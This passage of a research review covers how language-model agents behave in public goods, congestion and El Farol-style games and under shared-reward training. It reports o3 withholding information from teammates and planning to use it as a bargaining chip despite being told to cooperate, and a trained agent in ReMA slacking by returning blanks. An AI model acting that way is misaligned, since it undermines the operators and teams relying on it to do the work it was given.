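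Some newer models do cooperate less when they know the game is about to end, which hurts the group. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of ten-round games and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round. Yao and colleagues describe a more gradual decline in their bidding game, using a formula that shrinks an agent's weight on group welfare in proportion to the rounds left. An operator who wants agents to look after a shared resource should probably give them a long horizon without a definite last round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used only one prompt, so they did not test whether such a horizon would have saved their reserve.

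### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Gemini did better with more reasoning, which seems at odds with an earlier result. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, the type of game Willis and colleagues also used. Each agent received 20 tokens a round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the seven agents, so an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

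Before contributing, agents chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without these sanctions. Every agent also received 20 more tokens, which members of the first group could spend on sanctions. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. The researchers explained the payoffs but gave the agents no goal, so the study measures what models do by default.

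They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
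| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. In explaining its choices, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff in a group without sanctions. The pattern held when the game was changed, at least in single runs with Llama and o1-mini. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini contributed even less, although a higher multiplier reduces the agent's loss from contributing and increases the group's gain.

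But the study can't show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort. The models are also old. The researchers ran them between January and March 2025, and the newest came out that January.

Later results are more mixed. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games in 2026. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than reasoning ability did. Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning is a better test of reasoning's effect, because the developer stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time in both cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning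 and 26.5% with it. The exact ranking is less reliable because the nine strongest models each played only once per condition and only against fixed strategies.

How much newer reasoning models cooperate also depends strongly on their partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Selfish reasoning and a refusal to be exploited can look alike if a test only counts how often a model cooperates.

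*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of an explicitly private goal. In its version of the collective risk game, six agents start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a pool, or 20 each if they contribute equally. If they fall short, they lose everything they have left with probability *p*. The group benefits from reaching the target only if *p* is above one half.

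The researchers told some agents that only their own final payoff mattered to them. At a risk of 90%, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed their share, about 20 units each. With no risk, they contributed almost nothing. At a risk of 10%, where the group would do better to keep its money, Haiku and the Gemini model still contributed about 20, and only GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution, to 7.7.

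Extreme caution could explain this, but so could a habit of contributing an equal share whenever there is something to protect. A group that relies on this habit can fail if one member lacks it. In games without the selfish instruction, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When another model, Qwen3-235B, replaced one Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the last round and the others had contributed exactly their share.

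## Why do agents overload a resource when none of them gains from it?

In the congestion model and the energy experiment, an agent that took too much still got to use what it took. When two agents collided on one server, neither got anything. The same can happen with any number of agents when a resource is only worth using if few others use it.

The standard example is El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every Thursday whether to go, and who enjoy it only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other and know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast that they all share and act on turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

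In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) assign a gain to going to an uncrowded bar, a loss to going to a crowded one, and 0 to staying home. Everyone in a crowded bar would have done better to stay home, so an overload is a coordination failure and never a Nash equilibrium.

Arthur simulated the 100 people. Each had a private set of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60. When too many people forecast a crowd, few came, so the rules that predicted low numbers were right and gained users. This correction works because people use different rules, and Arthur left open what would happen if everyone had the same rules.

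The minority game, a simplified version of the bar problem, gives a partial answer. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang found that selfish players with varied strategies shared the winning places fairly well. They then repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. The group improved when copies could differ slightly from the original, but with exact copies it eventually left a large share of the winning places unfilled. Agents that run on the same language model may be more like these exact copies than like Arthur's varied crowd.

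### Requesting at random

One way for identical agents to avoid all doing the same thing is to decide by chance. Suppose each of N agents requests one unit with probability p, independently of the others. Total demand A then averages Np. The capacity-matching rule sets p = C/N, so that average demand equals the capacity C. The probability of an overload is

P(A > C) = Σ (N choose a) · pᵃ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ, summed over a from C + 1 to N

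With three agents and one unit, p is 1/3, and an overload occurs when two or three agents request the unit. The probability of exactly two requests is 6/27 and of three is 1/27, so the probability of an overload is 7/27, or 25.9%. With four agents and two units, p is 1/2, and an overload occurs when three or four agents make requests, which has a probability of 5/16, or 31.25%.

The rule is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a solution. In these small groups, agents that follow it overload the resource in more than a quarter of rounds and leave capacity unused in many others. In larger groups, overloads are more frequent but smaller relative to capacity. A hundred agents sharing 50 units exceed capacity in 46% of rounds, but rarely by more than 10 units. An operator who considers overload worse than unused capacity can choose a lower p.

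Random choice works worse when there are many small servers. Polenakis and colleagues describe a problem with as many restaurants as customers, in which a restaurant serves a meal only if exactly one customer arrives. When many customers choose at random, only about 37% get a meal.

### Correlated requests

When agents decide independently, the variance of total demand is Np(1 − p). If the requests of any two agents have correlation ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρp(1 − p), so

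Var(A) = Np(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between agents, the variance in demand is 1.6 times as large as it would be for independent agents in a group of four, and 20.8 times as large in a group of 100. A weak tendency to act alike therefore matters much more in big populations. When average demand equals capacity, wider swings in demand usually mean more and larger overloads.

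In *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* (1998), Johnson, Hart and Hui found this effect in simulations of Arthur's bar. They first estimated the fluctuations in attendance by assuming that everyone went independently with probability C/N, but the estimate was poor. It became accurate when they treated each group of people who used the same forecasting rule as a crowd that moves together. A crowd of *n* people contributes *n*² to the variance, while *n* independent people contribute only *n*.

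Correlation can't explain every overload, though. Suppose four agents share two units and together request two per round on average. Each overload takes at least three requests, so they can overload the resource in at most two thirds of rounds, however correlated their requests are. A higher rate means that the agents also request more than two units per round on average.

### Language models in the bar problem

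*The Coordination Gap* (2026) reports that in market-entry experiments, which resemble the bar problem, the number of people who enter comes close to capacity, although individual choices are hard to predict. Language models have done less well. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents shared one or two units for 30 to 100 rounds. They told each agent N, C and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, and asked it to maximise its total payoff. The agents could not communicate. An agent that requested a unit gained a point if demand stayed within capacity and lost a point otherwise.

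With four agents and two units, groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%. The capacity-matching rule would have produced overloads in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents found the same spurious patterns in the same short history and acted on them together. That can explain only part of the larger models' result. An overload requires requests for at least three units, so agents that requested two units on average could overload the resource in at most two thirds of rounds. The larger models must therefore have requested more than two units on average.

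The payoffs encouraged agents to overload the resource. An agent that stayed out gained a point if the others overloaded it but lost a point if they did not. If the other three agents follow the capacity-matching rule, the fourth wins 50% of the time by requesting and only 12.5% of the time by staying out. If all four request independently at the same rate, each can gain by changing its own rate unless the shared rate is about 65%. At that rate, the group overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, roughly what self-interested players would do without a way to coordinate.

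Self-interest does not explain an overload rate of 72.5%. Four independent agents with equal request rates would each have to request in about 74% of rounds to overload the resource that often. Any one of them would then win 41% of the time by staying out and 17% by requesting. If the 72.5% figure is right, the larger models were lowering their own win rates by requesting so often.

### Personality prompts

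Mori and Johnson also added a short personality description to the prompts. In some runs, three agents on larger models shared one unit and had the same personality.

| Agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Capacity-matching rule (calculated) | 25.9% |
| Fair coin (calculated) | 50% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

The optimists' prompt said they expected the bar not to be too crowded, and three agents with that expectation will usually crowd it. The contrarians' prompt told them to do the opposite of what most people would do, which fails when everyone has the same instruction.

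Correlation between the agents' choices in each round seems to have mattered little in these groups. The diversity scores that Mori and Johnson report imply typical correlations of only about 0.06 to 0.14. The agents mostly failed because they all requested too often. Three independent agents that each request in 80% of rounds would overload a one-unit resource in about 90% of rounds. The scores are limited, however, because they treat an agent that never changes its action as uncorrelated with the others.

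The risk-averse groups did about as well as the random rule, and the difference between 25% and 25.9% is well within chance. But their low overload left many agents waiting a long time for a unit. More than half of all risk-averse agents in the study belonged to a cluster whose members requested a unit in only 20% of rounds and whose longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents in this cluster never got a unit in 100 rounds, which an operator who watched only for overloads would not notice.

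### How reliable is the comparison of model sizes?

Mori and Johnson varied group size, capacity, model size, personality and the method of adding randomness together, so differences in the other settings could account for the gap between larger and smaller models. They give no confidence intervals for that gap. All the groups with a single personality used larger models, so those results can't separate the effect of personality from that of model size either. Groups of three or four are also far smaller than the populations that share a real service.

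The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Mori and Johnson sorted all 154 agents into three clusters by behaviour. Of the 20 agents in what they describe as the large-model experiments with groups of four, 19 fell into a cluster of 42 agents that took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. With two units, at least three of the four agents take part in every overload, so a rate of 72.5% would mean that the agents took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. The rates of those 19 agents would then add up to at least 9.9, but the rates of all 42 agents in the cluster add up to only about 8.7. Either the 72.5% comes from other runs or one of the figures is wrong, and the paper does not make clear which. The claim that larger models do worse is weak until somebody repeats the comparison.

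Mori and Johnson's models are also old. They include versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo from January and April 2024, and even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in single-round games without communication, telling each agent that the others ran on the same model. Its scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 as the Nash benchmark. In two-player games where the players gain by choosing different actions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to choose the same action.

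Two copies that respond identically could hardly score 0.86 in such a game. GPT's copies probably responded differently because the researchers queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. Anonymous users of a shared interface have no such labels. In congestion games with four to six agents, most of the open-weight models scored below the Nash benchmark. Sinishaw and colleagues left GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of these larger games because of the cost, so the two models' success with one partner may not carry over to larger groups.

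### Scarce and plentiful capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the ratio of capacity to the number of agents (C/N) determines whether more sophisticated agents help. Johnson had seven agents compete for between one and six units of a resource. The agents ran on versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters, which are very small by current standards. These models only forecast demand and did not choose whether to request a unit. Each model received a string of digits giving recent demand, but not C or N, and assigned a probability to each possible next digit. Outside code then added up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C to get *q*, the forecast chance that demand would stay within capacity.

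Another number, the agent's disposition *d*, set how far it followed or opposed the forecast. The code made the agent request a unit with probability

d · q + (1 − d) · (1 − q)

In the more complex versions, agents' dispositions changed in response to wins and losses, and in the most complex one, additional code sorted agents into groups that Johnson calls tribes. When C/N was below about one half, these agents overloaded the resource more often than seven independent coin-tossers using the capacity-matching rule. Above one half, they overloaded it less often than the coin-tossers, and almost never when capacity was plentiful.

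Much of this crossover seems to follow from the design. The dispositions start evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so for every agent that follows its forecast, another opposes it. If all the models make the same forecast, expected demand is 3.5 units whatever the forecast or the capacity. Dispositions shift later, but Johnson reports that demand in the version with tribes stayed around three or four units even when more was available. Seven agents tossing fair coins also request 3.5 units on average, and they produce the same crossover without a language model:

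| Capacity C | Overload with the capacity-matching rule | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

With one unit of capacity, Johnson's most elaborate agents overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% that fair coin flips would produce. The experiment is better evidence about demand that fails to adjust to capacity than about intelligence. Johnson recommends that seven electric vehicles sharing two charging stations run identical, cheap software. But the simplest agents did well because the code gave them the correct value of C/N. Cheap software without that number might do no better than coin flips.

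In this game, an agent that stays out of an overload wins the round. Johnson also found that some agents won 84.2% of rounds when there was only one unit, and describes them as profiting from the collective failure. But demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so nearly all of these wins came from not using the resource.

### What a penalty can change

A larger penalty for joining an overload reduces overload by making every agent request less. Suppose four identical agents share two units. A served request is worth 1, staying out is worth 0, and an overload serves nobody. If the agents all request independently at the same rate, the equilibrium depends on the penalty.

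| Arrangement | Rate of requests | Overload | Share of capacity used | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 50% | 31% | 50% | 0 |
| Penalty of 10 | 19% | 2% | 34% | 0 |
| Pairs take turns | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 1, the equilibrium is the capacity-matching rule. These payoffs differ from Mori and Johnson's only in that staying out is worth 0 in every round, and this change lowers equilibrium overload from 57% to 31%. Badly set incentives can therefore make a coordination problem worse.

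Raising the penalty to 10 almost eliminates overload, but two thirds of the capacity then goes unused. The agents are no better off with either penalty than if the resource did not exist, because at equilibrium requesting must be worth the same as staying out, which is worth 0. Taking turns gives each agent 0.5, but agents can't work out from a penalty when their turn is.

In a theoretical model, Polenakis and colleagues propose a bar that forecasts its attendance and adjusts its prices, which could at least keep average demand near capacity as conditions change. Prices may also help agents make different choices when, unlike in the example with identical agents, some jobs are more urgent than others. A higher price may then persuade agents with less urgent jobs to wait. This would help less if the agents were copies of one model doing similar jobs.

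Welfare can also change a lot while incentives stay the same. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play the bar game for 20 rounds. Each round, an agent scored 10 for going to an uncrowded bar, −2 for going to a crowded one and 1 for staying home. They varied only how many of the other agents' past choices each agent could see. Total welfare was calculated with later rounds counting slightly less. It was 192 when agents saw only their own history and the previous attendance, and 125 when they saw everyone's past choices. Sending six agents to the bar every round would have produced about 821, and keeping everyone at home about 128.

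The agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do, and the more shared history they saw, the more they reacted together. This is one small model, and Ilami and Heydari chose the payoffs and a prompt favouring the bar so that attendance would swing. But the result fits Arthur's argument, and a traffic warning sent to every agent at once could cause a similar swing. Agents that share one policy and see the same things need something to make them act differently, such as private random numbers. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) reports a proof that without randomness, such agents cannot reach the best payoff in games that require them to act differently.

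## What changes when every agent is told to serve the group?

If overload comes from agents pursuing their own payoffs, an obvious remedy is a collective instruction, a prompt that tells an agent to pursue the group's welfare as well as its own. Willis and colleagues tested such instructions in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, described each strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. The programs played the games, which made it practical to test large groups. A developer could also read a strategy in this form before deploying it.

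For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under collective instructions, which used four different words, and 512 under selfish ones. Games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Besides the public goods and collective risk games, the study included a game about a shared stock, such as a forest, from which each player takes either a full share or half a share. If everyone takes half a share when the stock is full, the stock grows back completely by the next round. If everyone takes a full share, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

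The table gives the rate of cooperation under collective instructions, then the rate under selfish ones.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

Selfish strategies almost always defect in the last of the seven rounds, and three quarters of the histories behind these averages lead up to that round. The rates therefore probably understate how often selfish strategies cooperate in earlier rounds.

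The collective instruction raised cooperation in every case, but the resulting strategies differed between models. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy was close to contributing only if all three other players had just contributed. Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one had. The strategies also depended on the exact word used in the instruction. In the shared-stock game, for all three models, strategies written under the word "collective" were more similar to the selfish strategies than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

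### Mixed groups and too much cooperation

Willis and colleagues then had each model's collective and selfish strategies play together in varying proportions. They measured welfare efficiency, which is 0 for the lowest total payoff possible in a game and 1 for the highest.

In the public goods game, efficiency collapsed for Claude and GPT once the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies often contributed in the first round. In the shared-stock game, Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of selfish and collective strategies, but a group of 64 collective strategies reached an efficiency of only 50%. A developer who tested Gemini's strategies only in small groups would have missed this problem. Claude's and GPT's all-collective groups did well at every size.

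The result was less expected in the collective risk game, where all three models did best when only about half of the strategies were collective, and adding more made the outcome worse. Once half the group has contributed, each further contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 1 without increasing the benefit of 2. The average payoff is 2.5 if exactly half contribute but 2 if everyone does, a loss of a fifth of the possible total.

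When players can't communicate, it makes sense for somewhat more of them to contribute than the target requires. If each of 64 players contributed with a probability of 50%, the group would miss its target in about 45% of rounds. The average payoff is highest, at about 2.35, when each contributes with a probability of about 63%. But agents that are all eager to help contribute far more often than that. They have been told to serve the group but not which half of them should contribute, the same problem they face when choosing between two servers.

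### What happens when users copy each other

A collective instruction also has to survive the choices of the people who write it. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom picks a model and either a collective or a selfish instruction. In each generation, every user's assistant plays at least four games in random groups. Each user *i* then meets a random peer *j* and copies that peer's model and instruction with probability

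1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Now and then a user also switches at random. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: efficiency | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
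| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, efficiency equals the share of players who contribute, so the low efficiency in groups of 64 means almost nobody contributed. The 23% in the collective risk game is no better, because a group of 64 scores 24% when nobody ever contributes. In the shared-stock game, an efficiency of 15% means the group harvested about 2.4 full stocks over the game, when it could have harvested 10.5.

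Small groups did better partly because chance sometimes puts several collective users together. Their group then earns more than other groups, and other users copy them. This hardly ever happens in a group of 64, so a selfish user nearly always earns more than a collective one in the same group. Over-contribution makes this worse in the collective risk game. When everyone else contributes, a player who stops gets 3 instead of 2 and doesn't endanger the target, so users see that being selfish earns more.

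The simulated users know how well their peers are doing and respond to nothing else, so the simulation leaves out brand loyalty, barriers to switching and objections to selfish assistants. Their choices are also quite random. In the main runs, where β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible difference in payoffs raises this to only 73%. Making users four times as sensitive to payoffs reduced the share of collective users to 3–6% in groups of 64. Making them a quarter as sensitive left 23–36%, with efficiency still at 26% or less. Willis and colleagues present the simulation as a guide to where imitation pushes a population, not as a forecast.

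Whether an instruction is labeled selfish or collective can also matter less than the strategies it produces. In the shared-stock game with groups of four and the more sensitive users, only 12% of the population had collective instructions. Efficiency was still 94%, because most users had adopted Gemini's selfish strategies, which preserve the stock in small groups.

### When helping costs nothing

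A company that runs all the agents can tell them all to serve the group and keep that instruction in place, but it only works if the agents act on it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping others. Ten copies of a model each worked on two tasks at a time for 20 rounds. Each task needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents, and a public directory listed who had what. Agents kept their own copy of any piece they sent, and could send unlimited messages without penalty. The prompt told them to cooperate to maximise "the system's overall revenue".

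Agents that ask for everything they need, answer every request and submit finished tasks immediately complete about 204 tasks. The models fell short of this by very different amounts. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents only had to send information and submit tasks, so a low score suggests that they failed to cooperate. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for information and submit tasks, so a low score suggests that they lacked competence.

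The researchers also tried two remedies. One added an explicit procedure to the prompt, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The other paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, which is 10% of the $10,000 that a task earned. Results are given as percentages of the 204 tasks.

| Model | Original prompt | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit procedure | Sharing bonus |
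|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The clearest case is o3, whose output nearly tripled with the bonus. It worked almost perfectly when software answered its requests, so it understood the task, but it did badly whenever it had to supply information to others. A search of the private notes that agents wrote each round found phrases about withholding information or bargaining with it in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 planned to use a piece of information as a bargaining chip, although nothing in the game called for bargaining.

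Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were also mainly unwilling to cooperate, but the evidence for these two models is weaker. Both did much worse when requests were automated than with the original prompt. If withholding were the whole problem, automating requests shouldn't have worsened their performance. Under automated requests, o3-mini still answered 76% of requests truthfully, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks it was able to complete, down from 95%. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. The large number of requests may have distracted it.

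The remedies don't clearly separate problems of cooperation from problems of competence either. The procedure told agents to send information and also how to ask for it, so it could improve both. It helped every model, and it helped more than the bonus did for every model except o3. The bonus could also add up, since the four pieces of information for one task could earn their senders up to $4,000 in total. The bonus may have worked partly by drawing agents' attention to sending information.

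The prompt may have encouraged rivalry by showing how much revenue each agent had earned. When the researchers hid these figures, along with public notices and the agents' own earlier notes, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, though its results varied widely between runs.

All eight models date from 2025. Nothing in the experiment is scarce, so it tests whether agents will help but not whether they will hold back. Still, if an operator writes only "maximise the group's revenue", the model has to work out what that requires. Spelling out the steps takes a few lines of prompt, and doing so doubled the output for GPT-5-mini.

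### When helping has a price

Newer models can work out very accurately whether helping pays. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave an agent a choice between answering its own question, worth 0.35, and paying a cost *k* to discover a danger that threatened another agent's decision. If the agent helped, the team succeeded. Success was worth 1 to the two agents together, and the helper received a share α of it. Helping therefore raised the team's total whenever *k* was below 0.65, but it raised the helper's own payoff only if

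α > 0.35 + k

The share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to help differed from the formula's value by only 0.013 on average. The differences for Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra were 0.030 and 0.024. Opus helped in 46% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 helped in 98%. But in a version where a real partner replaced the scripted one, Fable helped in only 6% of episodes at a cost of 0.15.

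The formula also shows that dividing a team reward can discourage agents from helping. If ten agents split a reward of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, so an agent that gave up 0.35 to secure the team reward would end up worse off, even if helping had no other downside. Each agent's incentive to help shrinks as the group grows, as in the congestion model.

### Training on one shared reward

A developer who trains all the agents together can avoid this dilution by giving each agent the full team score. This suits a team of agents working for one customer, but it isn't possible for assistants that rival companies train separately.

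In a common training method, the team attempts the same problem several times. Training strengthens what the agents did in attempts that scored above average and weakens what they did in the others. With a shared reward, every agent in a team receives the same signal:

A = (R − R̄) / σ

where R is the team's reward in this attempt, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts. An agent that did nothing in a successful team gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. An agent that did good work in a failed team is discouraged from doing it again. This is the credit assignment problem.

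Learning from a team score gets harder as the team grows. Suppose the score is the sum of *n* independent contributions that all vary equally. Each agent's contribution then accounts for 1/*n* of the variation in the score, or a quarter in a team of four and 1% in a team of 100. The rest is noise for that agent, and training needs roughly *n* times as many attempts to average it out. Restraint in using a large shared service is hard to learn this way, because one agent's extra request rarely determines whether the service overloads.

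Some agents also learn to leave the work to others. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied a system called ReMA, in which one agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. Both run on the same model and receive the same final reward. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding its message from the model and checking how much the next step changed. During training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often returned blanks or repeated the planner's words. Accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Adding a prompt discouraging trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the second agent's influence.

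The shared reward was one cause of the laziness, and the training formula was another. The formula divided the weight of each conversation by its number of turns, so if two conversations earned the same reward, a turn in a two-turn conversation counted three times as much as a turn in a six-turn one. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be short, so training favoured them. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Zhang and colleagues then added a reward for steps that influenced later ones, and another for discarding earlier work when starting afresh helped. With all three changes, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.4% on seven sets of problems, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent.

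Other researchers try to divide the credit more accurately. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) keeps a team reward but adds an individual one based on each agent's Shapley value, the average difference the agent makes when it joins different subsets of the team. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes one in which a language model reads the whole interaction and judges what each agent contributed. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) scores individual statements and requests within a message. Difference rewards, an older method, compare system welfare with and without an agent's action.

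Training agents on a shared reward can work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hires. Every agent received the same team reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. The researchers needed large batches of attempts to get a usable training signal, and they doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. They also didn't train a comparison team on individual rewards.

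### Team rewards against individual rewards

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared shared and individual rewards in *s³*. In their first task, each of four agents holds a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so the individually rewarded agents learned to read their colleagues' messages first, and many eventually stopped sending anything. If every agent waits, none can complete the list. Training produced this incentive failure, and the shared reward removed it.

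In the second task, agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones because reports from others helped each agent reach the exit. A shared reward therefore seems to matter most when an action helps only other agents.

The number task may also explain why these teams avoided laziness. If one agent stays silent, only that agent can still complete the list, and if two do, nobody can, so silence quickly lowers the score. In ReMA, the planner could often solve the problem alone, and the reward hardly depended on what its partner did. Jha and colleagues' task got harder in larger groups because each agent needed more messages to arrive and be recorded correctly. If each message has a 95% chance of doing so, an agent hears from all three colleagues in a team of four 86% of the time, but from all fifteen in a team of sixteen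 only 46% of the time. The trained teams still did well in groups larger than those they had trained in, but struggled at sixteen. The study used very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and one training run per condition.

Agents that learn to cooperate for a team reward may not cooperate in other settings. Zarov and colleagues tested their model on games it wasn't trained on. In a public goods game, its average contribution peaked halfway through training at 81% of what it had, then fell to 31% and ended at about half. In another game, eight agents could each take a safe payoff or try for a larger one that required six of them to join in. The share who tried fell from 98% to 56% as training went on. The agents increasingly doubted that the others would join, though their reasoning didn't become more selfish. When players in the public goods game could punish each other, contributions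 stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In a fishing game where the agents knew the sustainable quota, their requests exceeded it by at most 6%, and the stock never collapsed.

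## How should group welfare be defined and weighted in an agent's objective?

A developer who wants an agent to serve the group has to decide what counts as the group doing well. Most experiments so far have measured total payoff or total output. Average payoff ranks outcomes the same way as total payoff if the number of users is fixed. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a study of how planners should allocate scarce resources, compares this utilitarian approach with a Rawlsian one, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. Another measure, Nash welfare, multiplies everyone's payoffs together.

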